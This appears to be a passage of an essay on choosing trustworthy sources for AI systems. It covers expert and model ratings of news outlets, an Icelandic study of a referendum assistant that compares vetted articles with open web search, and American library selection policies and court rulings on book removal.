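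That limit probably explains a starker result from 2026. Wenzel Neves and colleagues compared expert ratings of 27 American and 20 German outlets with opinion surveys. The experts rated only two of the outlets as low or very low for factual reporting. In the United States, the experts' ratings correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust and at −0.47 with Republicans' trust. Republicans may therefore have trusted the outlets that experts rated highly less than the others, but the negative correlation was not statistically significant. In Germany, the correlation was 0.86 among people who broadly agree with the mainstream media and close to zero among those who reject them. A curator can therefore expect wide support for excluding a fake news site, but disagreement over which newspapers to include.

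Language models can rate sources more cheaply than people can. Yang and Menczer, in a version of their study revised in 2025, had nine models from 2024 rate more than 7,500 news sites from their web addresses alone. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with those of human experts. Some errors came from misidentifying the site, as when five of the nine models confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website with the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Seven of the nine rated left-leaning sites more favourably, relative to right-leaning ones, than the experts did. Larger models more often gave no rating for obscure sites, while smaller ones made more errors. *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, by Prama and Islam, reports the same pattern for the country's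 20 most popular outlets.

Ratings from the three models that Wenzel Neves and colleagues tested were much closer to the experts' ratings, at 0.80 to 0.84 for American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for German ones. The models may have memorised those ratings. One of them, GPT-oss-120b, named a rating organisation from the study in 1.8 percent of its explanations, which suggests that its training data included such ratings.

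### Why agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias

Goldman's point about followers also applies to raters, and several of these raters are not independent. One of the six sets that Lin and colleagues compared, the Iffy index, lists sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had already rated low. Another combines lists from other organisations. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models agree with one another because they learned from much of the same text. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models judge news brands, therefore treats a match with Media Bias/Fact Check as alignment with one professional standard, not as the truth about an outlet.

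Raters who never look at each other's work can still make the same mistake. For instance, they might all mark down sites without a corrections page, even though a two-person local paper may print its corrections in the next issue. Mizrahi cites evidence in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices, so expertise alone doesn't prevent such mistakes.

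A little algebra shows why the ratings can't reveal a shared bias. Suppose each rating is the sum of a site's real quality, a bias that all raters share, and the individual rater's own error, and that these three parts are unrelated. Write $V_Q$, $V_B$ and $V_E$ for how much each part varies from site to site (its variance). The correlation between two raters is then

$$r = \frac{V_Q + V_B}{V_Q + V_B + V_E}$$

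If the variances are 2, 0 and 0.5, there is no shared bias, the raters' ratings correlate with each other at 0.8, and they correlate with real quality at 0.89. If the variances are 1, 1 and 0.5, the ratings still correlate with each other at 0.8, but they correlate with real quality at only 0.63. Nobody who has only the ratings can tell these two cases apart. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the six sets dilutes a bias peculiar to one of them but keeps any bias common to all.

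To avoid this problem, a curator needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as Goldman's track records. The curator could compare a sample of a source's old claims with later court judgments, final election counts or audited accounts. This is slow, and it works only for claims that later events confirm or refute.

### Judging reliability without judging viewpoint

People disagree about whether reliability and political fairness can be treated as separate questions when choosing sources for a corpus, because reliability ratings often favor one political side. If right-leaning sites score worse on average, the raters may be biased against them, or the sites may publish more falsehoods.

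The best evidence that the two questions can have different answers comes from X, formerly Twitter, where users write corrections called Community Notes. X publishes a note only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 proposed notes. Republicans had written 60 percent of the posts that attracted a note and 70 percent of the posts whose notes were rated helpful. If partisanship alone explained the first figure, requiring agreement across the political divide should have narrowed the gap between the parties. Democrats posted more on X, so the gap was not due to a larger number of Republican posts.

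The study covers individual posts rather than outlets, and only posts that some user chose to challenge. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that a lopsided result means the rater is biased. A curator who applied one standard to every source might, without doing anything wrong, include more sources from one side than the other.

Raters' own definitions give reason to doubt that credibility can be separated from political position. Media Bias/Fact Check describes its "least biased" group as "the most credible media sources", according to *Charting the Information and Misinformation Landscape to Characterize Misinfodemics on Social Media*. A curator who follows that description favours the political centre before checking any facts. The centre also differs between countries. Wenzel Neves and colleagues warn that the site's left-to-right scale was made mainly for the United States and may misplace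 German outlets.

Better definitions would solve that problem, but someone would still have to decide which facts matter. Suppose burglaries in a town have halved in ten years but risen since last spring. One newspaper reports the fall and another reports the rise, both accurately. A rater who calls either of them misleading has decided which comparison readers should care about. The same difficulty can affect whole fields. Goldman mentions feminist philosophers' argument that a community of experts that excludes certain viewpoints may fail to collect some of the relevant evidence or to see its significance. This could happen even if the remaining members all agreed and every claim they published was true.

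The case for separating reliability from bias is stronger for claims that people can check than for omission and emphasis. Reliability, defined as the probability that a claim is true, doesn't cover what a source leaves out or emphasises. That is why accurate documents could still pull Claude Opus 4.8's answers to one side in the experiment by Yang, Dong and colleagues. No reliability rating would have excluded those documents, so the curator has to judge the balance of the whole collection separately. Ad Fontes Media makes a similar division by giving each article separate scores for reliability and bias, from at least three analysts who between them lean left, right and centre. With two scores, a publisher whose site is missing from an allow-list can at least find out whether to dispute the facts or the politics.

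## An Icelandic test of vetted articles against open web search

Most reliability ratings apply to whole websites, but a curator also needs to know how reliable the particular pages behind an AI system's answers are. In 2026 Einarsson and colleagues paid five people to judge such pages one at a time. The answers came from an assistant that the University of Iceland was preparing for Evrópuvefur, its public information service on the European Union. Icelanders were due to vote on 29 August on whether to resume talks about joining the EU.

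The assistant either answered only from articles the service's editors had approved or searched the open web. With web search it answered far more questions, but the reviewers objected to at least one source in about a third of those answers. They rarely objected to the vetted articles, but the assistant left about half the questions unanswered when it was limited to them.

### Two answers to every question

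Evrópuvefur opened in 2011, during Iceland's earlier attempt to join the EU, and published little after the talks stopped in 2013. By then 87 contributors had written 742 articles, each answering one question. About 670 of these concerned the EU and became the assistant's closed corpus, though nobody had updated them since 2013. Iceland's foreign ministry paid for the 2026 study but had no part in it, and the service is editorially independent.

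The assistant had no users yet, so the researchers had to generate questions. They took passages from esbvaktin.is, a fact-checking site that a doctoral student at the university built to follow the referendum debate. They used software to group the passages by theme. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then wrote questions from them, and a second model checked that each question made sense on its own. The final 287 questions covered the arguments of each camp, policy, history, common misconceptions, comparisons with countries such as Norway, and the referendum itself.

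Gemini then answered each question twice. For one answer, the software found the closest Evrópuvefur articles and gave them to the model, with an instruction to say so if they didn't contain enough information. For the other, the model searched the web itself. Its instructions listed nearly 100 preferred sites, but the software did not enforce the list.

Three master's students, a doctoral student and an undergraduate, all studying social science at the university, reviewed the answers. The researchers chose them for their knowledge of European affairs and paid them about €10 per answer. The reviewers marked each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as accuracy and readability, and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit. In about eight weeks they completed 551 evaluations of 449 answers, 262 from the vetted articles and 187 from web search.

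They also edited 103 answers and marked them ready to publish, but it is unclear whether the assistant opened to the public before the vote. The assistant's results therefore come from testing, and real voters might have asked it different questions. Icelanders rejected the talks by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, according to Xinhua's *Icelanders vote against resuming EU accession talks* (2026).

### Which sources the reviewers rejected

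The reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers, or 35 percent. They flagged 110 sources in total, 87 as untrustworthy and 23 as irrelevant. These were only about a tenth of all the web sources cited, but they affected many answers because each answer cited nearly six sources on average.

Reviewers flagged a source in only 6 percent of the answers from vetted articles, but this doesn't measure how much more trustworthy those articles were than the web pages. The review form let them flag an Evrópuvefur article only for being out of date, because the researchers assumed that any article the editors had approved was trustworthy. Reviewers could also see which kind of source they were judging, and may have been more suspicious of web pages.

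In their 77 comments on web sources, they objected to partisan outlets 17 times and to opinion pieces 16 times, and asked 15 times for the original source instead of a report about it. They complained less often about blogs, Wikipedia and broken links.

Few of these complaints are about accuracy. A partisan source can still be reliable. One reviewer flagged an unfamiliar news site but said its information seemed correct because Evrópuvefur had an article on the same subject. The 35 percent figure measures how often a page fell short of what the reviewers thought a public service should cite. The share of answers that relied on a false claim may well be lower.

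The flags also show why rating a whole outlet can mislead. Vísir, a popular news site, received eight flags, but every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public. A curator who excluded Vísir because of those flags would also lose its news reporting.

A count of flags can't show which good sources the system ignored. The assistant didn't cite RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in any of its 287 web answers. In a 2024 national survey, 62 percent of people with an opinion considered RÚV politically independent, the highest share among the eleven outlets compared. Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster that openly opposes EU membership, had the lowest share, at 15 percent, but the assistant cited it in 30 answers.

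A shortage of good pages may explain some of this, since only about 370,000 people speak Icelandic. But several reviewers pointed out that Evrópuvefur itself had a better article than the page the assistant cited.

### What the vetted articles left unanswered

Reviewers judged that the assistant answered the question in 91.5 percent of evaluations with web search and 48.5 percent with the vetted articles. Of the 179 questions they reviewed both ways, the assistant answered 82 only with web search and 8 only with the vetted articles. The vetted articles therefore covered only a modest share of the questions.

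When the articles fell short, the assistant usually said in effect that Evrópuvefur's material did not contain enough information. This disclaimer appeared in 87 percent of the evaluations in which an answer from the corpus failed to address the question. It also appeared in 70 percent of all answers from the corpus, so some answers that carried it must have said enough to pass. Lai and Huang had found that some models mostly guess when a passage lacks the answer. The instruction to admit a gap probably helped here.

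The marking scheme counted an honest abstention as a failure, often on several criteria at once. The researchers therefore compared the two methods again, using only the evaluations in which the reviewer thought the question had been answered:

| Criterion | Vetted articles, all | Web search, all | Vetted articles, answered only | Web search, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
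| Reads well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |

With unanswered questions set aside, the answers from vetted articles were better written and closer to publication than those from web search, and the small difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Reviewers also judged their sources relevant more often, 78 percent of the time against 65 percent for web search. But this comparison favours the corpus, because it keeps only the questions that the articles covered. When the researchers took the 179 questions reviewed both ways and dropped only the criterion about answering the question, web search kept a modest lead, averaging 4.75 out of 6 against 4.19 for the vetted articles.

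Coverage was low partly because the articles predated the debate that the questions came from by thirteen years. A corpus of recent news would cover current events better. ChatEurope, a European media project, bases its chatbot's answers only on vetted news articles. But the Icelandic assistant also left 55 percent of the questions about historical context unanswered, so newer articles alone might not have closed the gap.

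The choice of questions probably helped web search. The researchers drew them from esbvaktin.is, and the assistant then cited that site 84 times, more than any other. Questions from the public might not have had a page that answered them so directly.

Einarsson and colleagues conclude that open web search gives a service more coverage but less trust than a vetted corpus. In their figures, about 65 percent of the web answers had no flagged source, and 93 percent of those answered the question. So roughly 60 percent of web answers answered the question and had no source that a reviewer rejected, which is more than the 48.5 percent for the corpus. However, a voter using the assistant would not have had the flags to identify those answers.

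### Whether a reader could spot the weak sources

The quality of the writing would have been little help in spotting web answers with a flagged source. Of those answers, 73 percent read well, compared with 83 percent of the other web answers. They also did slightly worse at answering the question (90 against 93 percent), keeping to the subject (90 against 95) and avoiding invented claims (84 against 92).

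None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that an answer's fluency and relevance don't indicate whether its sources are sound. But all four differences point in the same direction, and only 65 answers were flagged, so there may be a weak relationship, though too weak to help someone judge a single answer.

The reviewers' overall judgement differed much more between the two groups. They considered 47 percent of the answers with flagged sources publishable after minor edits, compared with 81 percent of the others. But they made that judgement in the same sitting in which they flagged the sources, so their opinion of the sources probably influenced it. An editor who read only an answer's text might not have noticed anything wrong.

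### A list of trusted sites in the instructions

The assistant cited these sources despite instructions to prefer the listed sites and to avoid relying on blogs, opinion columns and partisan websites for facts. To measure the effect of these instructions, the researchers ran a separate experiment in April 2026. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the 287 questions twice more, once with the full instructions and once without the section on choosing sources. Of the 574 requests, 549 produced an answer.

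With that section, 21 percent of 1,183 citations went to listed sites, compared with 12 percent of 1,330 without it. The instructions nearly doubled the share, but about four in five citations still went to other sites. The researchers removed the advice about blogs and partisan sites along with the list, so the list alone may have had an even smaller effect. The reliability labels that Yang, Song and colleagues tested had a similarly weak effect.

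The experiment measured how closely the model followed the list, but following it more closely would not always have improved the sources. The list included RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, but left out its Icelandic counterpart, RÚV, so every citation of RÚV counted as a departure from the list. Nobody reviewed the sources cited in this experiment.

The assistant did cite RÚV this time, 50 times with the list and 50 times without. It cited Útvarp Saga 10 times in each version. Its citations of Icelandic news also no longer leaned towards outlets with right-leaning audiences, as they had in the main study. Yet the model, questions and search tool were the same, and the instructions were nearly identical.

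Einarsson and colleagues identify two differences between the main study and the experiment. In the main study, the model wrote an ordinary answer with its references at the end, and software extracted them. In the experiment, the model had to return its citations as a separate, structured list, and software followed each link to its final page. The two sets of answers were also produced a few days apart, and search results could have changed in that time.

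The study can't show whether requiring a structured list changed which pages the model chose to cite or whether the new method only recorded them differently. An operator who has checked which sources a system cites should check again after even a minor change to the software. An enforced allow-list would at least keep unlisted sites out, however the model returned its citations.

### How far the reviewers agreed

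Only 82 of the 449 answers, or 18 percent, had more than one reviewer. On those answers, reviewers agreed 66 percent of the time about whether the question had been answered and 63 percent of the time about whether the text was publishable. This disagreement is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 91.5 to 48.5 percent, but it makes the smaller differences less certain.

The flags are harder to check because two reviewers independently flagged a source in the same answer only six times, which is too few to measure how well they agreed. So the 35 percent figure depends mostly on individual reviewers' opinions.

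The reviewers might also have shared a bias, which their agreement would not reveal. All five studied at the same school of the university and knew European affairs well, and the researchers acknowledge that people might see them as pro-EU. The reviewers were told to judge sources by editorial standards, not political position, but one still gave Útvarp Saga's opposition to EU membership as a reason to doubt the station.

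The reviewers' other judgments suggest that they weren't simply marking down one political side. The audience of *Viðskiptablaðið*, a business newspaper, leans as far right as Útvarp Saga's, yet the paper drew no flags in the 11 answers that cited it. But its readers are more internationalist than the population, so the lack of flags is weak evidence about a possible bias on the EU. Stronger evidence against such a bias comes from a reviewer who flagged an article as not neutral because it was published by the European Movement, which campaigns for European integration.

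### Whether to enforce a list

Since the model largely ignored the suggested list, the service could have enforced one in software. Einarsson and colleagues accept that this would make the sources more reliable, but they worry that it would concentrate editorial power in whoever maintains the list. They consider that uncomfortable for a public body and at odds with open access to information. People disagree about what makes a source trustworthy, and the researchers doubt that an AI system's provider should settle this. They would rather services measured and disclosed how trustworthy their sources are, and they mention independent labels and letting users choose the sites as less restrictive options.

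But editorial power remains even when a service doesn't enforce a list of sources. In the web answers, the search tool and the model selected the sources, and they left out the country's most widely used news outlet without explanation. Evrópuvefur's editors had exercised the same kind of power when they approved the articles in the corpus. A published list at least lets people see what the curator chose and object to it.

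Because the researchers printed the full list from the assistant's instructions, anyone can see that it omits RÚV. It also places the Irish branch of the European Movement under "Reputable news outlets", although the instructions warn against using advocacy groups as evidence for factual claims.

Those faults also support the researchers' caution. Software that enforced this list would have blocked every RÚV report, along with about four-fifths of everything the model cited when it had the list. The experiment did not test how many questions the assistant could still have answered. An enforced list seems defensible for a public service if outsiders can read it and get mistakes corrected, but the mistakes in this list needed correcting before it could be enforced.

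The researchers also suggest extending and maintaining the vetted collection, and letting the web version use Evrópuvefur's own articles. They had kept the service's site off the suggested list so that they could test the other sources. Adding it might achieve little, because the list had only a weak influence on the model. It would be more dependable for the software to retrieve the closest vetted articles itself, as it already did for the closed corpus, and give them to the model alongside the web results.

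## How libraries choose books and answer challenges

Einarsson and colleagues worried that an enforced list of sources would give too much power to whoever maintains it. American librarians have had the same worry for generations, because somebody chooses every library's collection. They address it with a written policy on how they choose and a formal review for anyone who objects to a choice. Neither settles what happens when a library's governing board and its librarians disagree. American judges have been divided over that since 1982, though appeals courts sided with public officials in the leading cases of 2025 and 2026.

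### A policy written before anyone complains

The American Library Association, the main professional body for American librarians, says in its *Selection & Reconsideration Policy Toolkit for Public, School, & Academic Libraries* that every library should have a written policy approved by its governing board. The policy should cover the library's mission, who chooses materials, the criteria they use, and how the library handles gifts, controversial material and complaints. It should also cover weeding, the routine removal of worn or superseded books.

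A resident who asks about a book should be told which criterion the library used to select it and the job title of the person who chose it. In Texas, the law partly determines who chooses. *Little v. Llano County* (2025), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, explains that each county's librarian decides which books to buy, under the general supervision of the county's elected commissioners. It is the most important recent decision on library books.

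Libraries' selection criteria tend to be broad, such as accuracy, literary merit, local demand and balance across the collection. A book can meet one and fail another, so a selection policy limits disputes over a book but doesn't settle them. The board's approval of the policy helps the librarian more than the criteria do, because a board member who dislikes a purchase has already agreed to the rule used to choose it.

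### Selecting and censoring

Librarians turn down far more books than they buy, so a critic can fairly ask how selection differs from censorship. The library scholar Lester Asheim gave what became the profession's standard answer in a 1953 essay, "Not Censorship But Selection". Readers can't find the book in either case, so Asheim distinguished the two by how people decide. In his account, a selector looks for reasons to keep a book, judges it as a whole, and trusts readers to think for themselves. A censor looks for reasons to reject the book, may condemn it for one passage or for something the author did, and wants to protect readers from what they read.

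Under Asheim's test, whether a librarian has censored a book depends on the reason for the decision. Suppose a librarian has the money to buy a memoir by a transgender teenager and has read several good reviews, but passes over it to avoid an angry meeting. That is censorship under the test, even though nobody outside the library may notice it. If a librarian in the next town takes the same memoir off the shelf because the copy is falling apart, and orders another, that isn't censorship, though it may look like it.

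That seems the right answer, but it depends on knowing the librarians' reasons. Removing a book usually leaves some evidence, such as a catalogue entry, a complaint or an email from an official. A decision not to buy one leaves almost none, and the librarian can always cite the budget. So although Asheim's distinction applies equally to both books, outsiders can usually apply it only to the one that was removed.

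The test also doesn't always favour librarians. A school board member who reads a whole novel, looks for its merits and still thinks it wrong for twelve-year-olds is acting as a selector, while a librarian who rejects a book unread because of the author's politics is not.

### One complaint from form to decision

In an invented case, a nurse finds that the town library lends a bestselling fasting guide that tells people with diabetes to stop taking insulin. The nurse talks to a supervisor, isn't satisfied, and asks for a form. The steps after that come from the American Library Association's *Formal Reconsideration*, updated in November 2026.

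The nurse uses the form to list concerns about the book and reasons for reconsidering it. The staff promptly acknowledge the form and explain the steps and timetable. They note whether the nurse is acting alone or for a group, has read the whole book, and wants a particular action. Then they prepare a file for the director with a summary of the book, the selection criteria it meets, its awards and positive reviews, how often people have borrowed it, and how many nearby libraries own it.

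The file is weighted towards keeping the book, since the association's list doesn't include negative reviews or criteria the book fails. High borrowing figures are a good defence of a novel that critics often target, but if a book gives wrong advice about insulin, frequent borrowing makes the problem worse.

A committee then reviews the complaint. The American Library Association's *Reconsideration Committees* advises the director, or the principal in a school, to recruit an odd number of members to prevent tied votes. The members read the entire book, reviews of it and the library's policy, and weigh the book's merits and faults as a whole.

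Reading the whole work matters a great deal for fiction. The most challenged title of 2025, according to the American Library Association (2026), was Patricia McCormick's *Sold*, a novel about a girl sold into prostitution. Someone who saw only a few pages could easily mistake its purpose. The rule suits the nurse's complaint less well, because one sentence about insulin can hurt a reader even if the other chapters are sensible, and an AI system that retrieves single passages might show a user only that sentence.

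Under the association's rule, the book stays on the shelf during the review. Otherwise anyone could remove a book for weeks just by filling in a form. A 2023 Florida law, House Bill 1069, does the opposite. When a parent or resident objects that a school library book is pornographic or depicts sexual conduct, the school must remove it within five school days and keep it from students until the board decides (*Penguin Random House v. Gibson*, M.D. Fla. 2025). The association's rule can leave a dangerous diet book available during the review, while Florida's can take books away from students because of one mistaken objection.

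Suppose the committee votes three to two to recommend keeping the guide, because many people ask for it. It could also have recommended moving or removing the guide. Its report includes the minority's view that the library's own policy also requires accuracy. The director or the board then decides, and the library sends the nurse a personal written reply.

The nurse can appeal if the policy allows it, and the minority report makes appealing much easier. In its *Statement of Policy*, the American Library Association recommends that people who want a book removed and people who want it kept both be able to appeal to the governing board. The board's decision is final, and the policy should state how long it stands before anyone can challenge the book again.

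The procedure's independence is weak because the director, who recruits the reviewers, is often responsible for the original choice. The association advises keeping the reviewers' names private, though a library may disclose whether each is, say, a teacher or a parent. This protects them from harassment but makes it hard for the nurse to find out whether any of them knows about diabetes.

### Limits on who may complain

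Some people challenge long lists of titles they found online. In its November 2026 guidance, the American Library Association advises libraries to define who may bring a challenge, accept one title per form, reject incomplete forms and limit how many items a person can challenge, for example to one a month or three a year.

One objection is that such limits shut out real complaints. If only residents may complain, a nurse from the next county can't challenge the fasting guide, though the advice is just as dangerous whoever notices it. With a limit of three challenges a year, a parent who finds five inaccurate books in the science section would have to wait until the next year to challenge the last two. And if a decision stands for several years, a new medical finding might not be considered until that period ends.

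The American Library Association's older advice supports the objection. Its *Guiding Principles for All Types of Libraries*, last updated in 2018, says that any person may raise a concern and expect the library to take it seriously. Its *Statement of Policy*, from the same year, warns school districts that tight limits may lead people to look for ways around the procedure, while loose limits let pressure groups overwhelm it.

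Limits on the number of complaints seem easier to defend than limits on who may complain. A committee that has to read every book in full can't review 300 titles at once, and someone with a single serious complaint loses little by waiting a month. But where people live doesn't affect whether their complaints are correct. A library could reserve its formal procedure for residents while letting anyone report a factual error, and it could reopen a decision when new evidence appears.

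The association's guidance gives complainants some reason to doubt that they will get a neutral hearing. Its suggested questions for staff after a decision include whether the community kept its access to the book and whether the library gained allies, but not whether the complaint was right.

### Who brings the challenges

Most challenges no longer come from a parent with one book. The American Library Association's *Censorship by the Numbers* (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

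| Who led the attempt | Share |
|---|---|
| Boards and administrators | 40% |
| Elected officials and government | 31% |
| Pressure groups | 21% |
| Parents | 3% |
| Library patrons | 1% |
| Other or unknown | 4% |

The first three groups make up 92 percent, up from 72 percent in 2024. The association documented challenges to 4,235 different titles, compared with an average of 273 a year from 2001 to 2020. Libraries removed 5,668 books in response and restricted access to another 920. Those totals exceed the number of different titles because people challenged some titles in more than one place.

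The 92 percent appears to be a share of titles, not of complaints. The 5,668 removals were 66 percent of all the books challenged, so the total was about 8,600. Organised campaigns and officials targeted 7,884 of these, or 92 percent. An official who challenges 500 books therefore counts as much as 500 parents who challenge one each. Only 487 incidents involved books, an average of about 18 titles each, so parents may well have started more than 3 percent of the incidents.

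The association also campaigns against book removals. Its data miss many cases because they come from news stories and confidential reports by library staff. It describes the officials and boards as swayed by pressure groups, but some may simply have disliked the books or been trying to obey a new state law.

Even with those reservations, the figures show a gap in the procedure, which is designed for outsiders to complain and the board to judge. In 2025, boards, administrators and other officials led the attempts against 71 percent of the titles. Officials don't need a form, so limits on who may submit one hardly affect them. Readers may also have to appeal to the same people who wanted the book removed.

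### What the Supreme Court left open

Readers can also go to court. In the 1970s a school board on Long Island removed books by Kurt Vonnegut, Richard Wright and others from its school libraries, and a student named Steven Pico sued. His case, *Board of Education v. Pico*, reached the Supreme Court in 1982, but the justices disagreed so widely that they settled very little.

Three justices, led by William Brennan, thought the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave students a right to receive information. In their view, a school board could not remove books to keep students from ideas it disliked, though it could remove books that were "pervasively vulgar". Harry Blackmun agreed with much of this but did not think a state had any duty to provide students with particular ideas. Byron White gave Pico's side its fifth vote without deciding the constitutional question. The other four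 justices dissented.

Brennan's opinion is therefore a plurality, meaning it had the most support on the winning side but not a majority of the court. Lower courts don't have to follow a plurality as they would a majority, but many treated Brennan's view as a guide, and people who sued over library books relied on it for four decades.

### Llano County

Llano County in Texas has about 21,000 people and three library branches. In 2021 some residents complained about books on sex, gender or race, and about humorous children's books such as *I Need a New Butt!* Officials removed seventeen books from one branch, including Isabel Wilkerson's *Caste* and a sex education book for children aged ten and up. Seven library users sued in 2022. A federal district judge found that officials had probably removed the books to keep readers from particular views, and ordered them to return the books.

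Accounts differ even on who removed the 17 books. Llano County says in its Supreme Court *Brief in Opposition* that the library director alone chose them, without having read them, while weeding nearly 8,000 books in the normal way. The Fifth Circuit majority ruled for the county but wrote that the commissioners ordered the removal in response to public complaints.

The court ruled on 23 May 2025. Ten of the 17 participating judges agreed that library users can't invoke a right to receive information to challenge a book's removal. They reasoned that this right protects people from a government that blocks someone else's speech, but doesn't oblige the government to supply books. They added that readers can still buy the book or borrow it elsewhere. They also argued that if a court could order a library to keep a book, it could equally order the library to buy one, since in both cases the reader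 can't get the book from the library.

Like Asheim's essay, the majority's last argument starts from the fact that selection and censorship can leave the same books on the shelf. Asheim thought that motives distinguish the two, but the majority thought that judges had no workable way to tell the motives apart. It pointed to the three judges who first heard the case, two of whom had ruled for the readers but disagreed about nine of the 17 books.

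Stephen Higginson wrote the dissent, which six other judges joined. According to *Book 'Em* (2025), a post on the legal blog 600 Camp, they argued that the First Amendment protects access to ideas in public libraries, and warned about officials who remove books. As the majority describes the dissent, it would forbid officials to remove books because they find them "inappropriate, offensive, or otherwise undesirable". It would not let readers demand that a library buy a book. The dissenters thought that removing a book imposes an official orthodoxy in a way that not buying one doesn't.

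The majority replied that a library can impose an orthodoxy just as effectively by refusing to buy books, which seems correct. But the difference in evidence supports the dissent better than the argument the majority answered. Courts often act only on wrongs that someone can prove, and the motive for a removal that officials discussed in a series of emails is much easier to prove than the motive for not ordering a book.

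### Whether a library's choices are government speech

The majority opinion's second argument is broader. The Free Speech Clause doesn't require a government to be neutral when it speaks for itself. A health department can tell people not to smoke without giving tobacco companies equal space. The question is when a government that displays other people's work is speaking for itself.

In 2009 the Supreme Court held that a Utah city was speaking when it chose which privately donated monuments to put in a park, so it could refuse one from a religious group. In 2022 the court held that Boston was not speaking when it let private groups raise their flags on a city flagpole, so it could not refuse a Christian flag. Judges decide whether a government is speaking by looking at the history of the practice, who the public would think is speaking, and how much control the government has exercised.

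According to this part of the opinion, a library is like the park. It tells the public which books it considers worth reading, though it doesn't speak through the words of each novel. On that view, a reader can protest or vote but can't sue under the Free Speech Clause.

Only seven of the 17 judges joined this part, so it too is a plurality opinion. But the law firm Cahill reported it as the court's holding in *Fifth Circuit Holds That Government Speech Doctrine Applies* (2025), and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, credited it to the ten-judge majority. The lack of a majority may matter to authors and publishers, because the binding part of the ruling concerns readers who claim a right to receive information, while authors and publishers claim a right to reach readers. The government speech argument would defeat both claims.

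On 8 December 2025, the Supreme Court refused the readers' request to review the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Little v. Llano County*. The lead plaintiff, Leila Green Little, told Publishers Weekly that the court gave no explanation. The refusal leaves the ruling in force in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but it isn't a decision on who was right.

### The Eighth Circuit and the disputes of 2026

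The Eighth Circuit, which covers Iowa and six other states, had seemed to take the opposite view. Iowa passed a law in 2023 that bars school libraries from holding any book that describes a sex act. In August 2024 the court rejected the idea that removing such books was government speech, according to the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation that was suing the state. But the court lifted the order that had blocked the law and sent the case back to the lower court.

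The Eighth Circuit retreated when the case returned. In *Penguin Random House v. Robbins*, decided on 6 April 2026, three judges described the court's 2024 passage as an expression of doubt. They didn't decide whether school libraries are government speech, because they found that a school library is part of the curriculum and that a state can therefore restrict its books for any reason "reasonably related to legitimate pedagogical concerns". The Supreme Court had set that standard in 1988 in a case about a student newspaper. The judges thought Iowa's law would probably meet it.

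The two circuits therefore disagree less than people claimed in 2025, and they were considering different libraries. The Eighth Circuit's reasoning about a curriculum doesn't obviously extend to a public library that serves adults. The court later declined to rehear the case. According to Penguin Random House, the publishers filed a new complaint on 27 July 2026 seeking protection for nine specific books, including *1984* and *Brave New World*.

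Two federal judges in Florida reached opposite results in book ban lawsuits within two months of each other in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida book ban challenge lawsuits reach appellate courts*. One ruled against House Bill 1069. The other held that a county school board was speaking for the government when it removed *And Tango Makes Three*, a picture book about two male penguins who raise a chick. The House Bill 1069 case went to the Eleventh Circuit, where 21 states supported Florida in the Arkansas Attorney General's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

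When judges at the April 2026 hearing asked how far Florida's argument went, the state's lawyers accepted that a school library could lawfully stock only books by Republican authors, or only books against the oil industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Book Removal Is 'Government Speech,' Florida Tells 11th Circuit* (2026). In October the same court ruled that lawyers may question school board members under oath about removing books, as Waagmeester reported in *School board members can be deposed for removing library books* (2026). Such questioning is one of the few ways to find out whether an official acted as Asheim's selector or as the censor. It would be of little use if the choice were government speech, because the official's motive would not matter under the Free Speech Clause.

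Results elsewhere are mixed. In January 2026, a Colorado school district dropped its appeal of an order to restore 19 books, according to Publishers Weekly. In 2022, Missouri made it a crime for school staff to give students sexually explicit material, and schools pulled hundreds of books. A judge ruled the law unconstitutional in 2025, and the state's supreme court heard the appeal in September 2026 (Kellogg, 2026, *Missouri Supreme Court to decide legality of statute that prompted removal*).

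### Elected boards or librarians

One argument for elected boards is that somebody has to choose books with public money, and voters can replace a board that chooses badly but not a librarian. This gives the public a say without requiring a judge to read every disputed book.

Librarians' choices aren't neutral either. The Fifth Circuit majority quotes a Texas state manual that instructs librarians to discard books with outdated ideas about gender roles, as well as unbalanced or inflammatory items on immigration. A handbook from the American Library Association's publisher recommends removing items that fail to reflect diversity. These are judgements about viewpoint, even if many readers would agree with them. Supporters of boards ask why, if the law allows librarians to make such judgements, it should forbid the public's representatives from making them.

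It is also hard to write a rule that restrains boards without restricting librarians. When pressed at the hearing, the Llano plaintiffs' lawyer maintained that a library could not remove a former Klan leader's book because it disliked the book's racism, a result hardly anyone wants. School boards are also responsible for other people's children. When the Eighth Circuit ruled for Iowa, the state's attorney general welcomed a victory for "parental rights and local control" (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Celebrates Win for Iowa Parents after Court Decisions*, 2026).

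The case for letting librarians decide rests on their knowledge and on the treatment of minorities. A librarian who follows the policy applies criteria set before the dispute and considers the whole book. The federal court for the Middle District of Florida found that Florida schools had removed Toni Morrison's *The Bluest Eye* and Jack Kerouac's *On the Road* because of passages in them, not because librarians had judged the books unsuitable. About 94 percent of the titles challenged nationally in 2025 were on lists of several books, and the association says the challengers had often not read the books.

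Elections are also a weak safeguard for an unpopular book. A voter casts one vote on taxes, roads and everything else, and most school students can't vote. A majority may be happy with a board that removes what a minority wants to read. The other remedy, buying the book, is least useful to people who rely on a free library. The Freedom to Read Foundation (2026), in a brief to another appeals court, argued that copies elsewhere don't undo the violation and that a school library is distinct from the curriculum.

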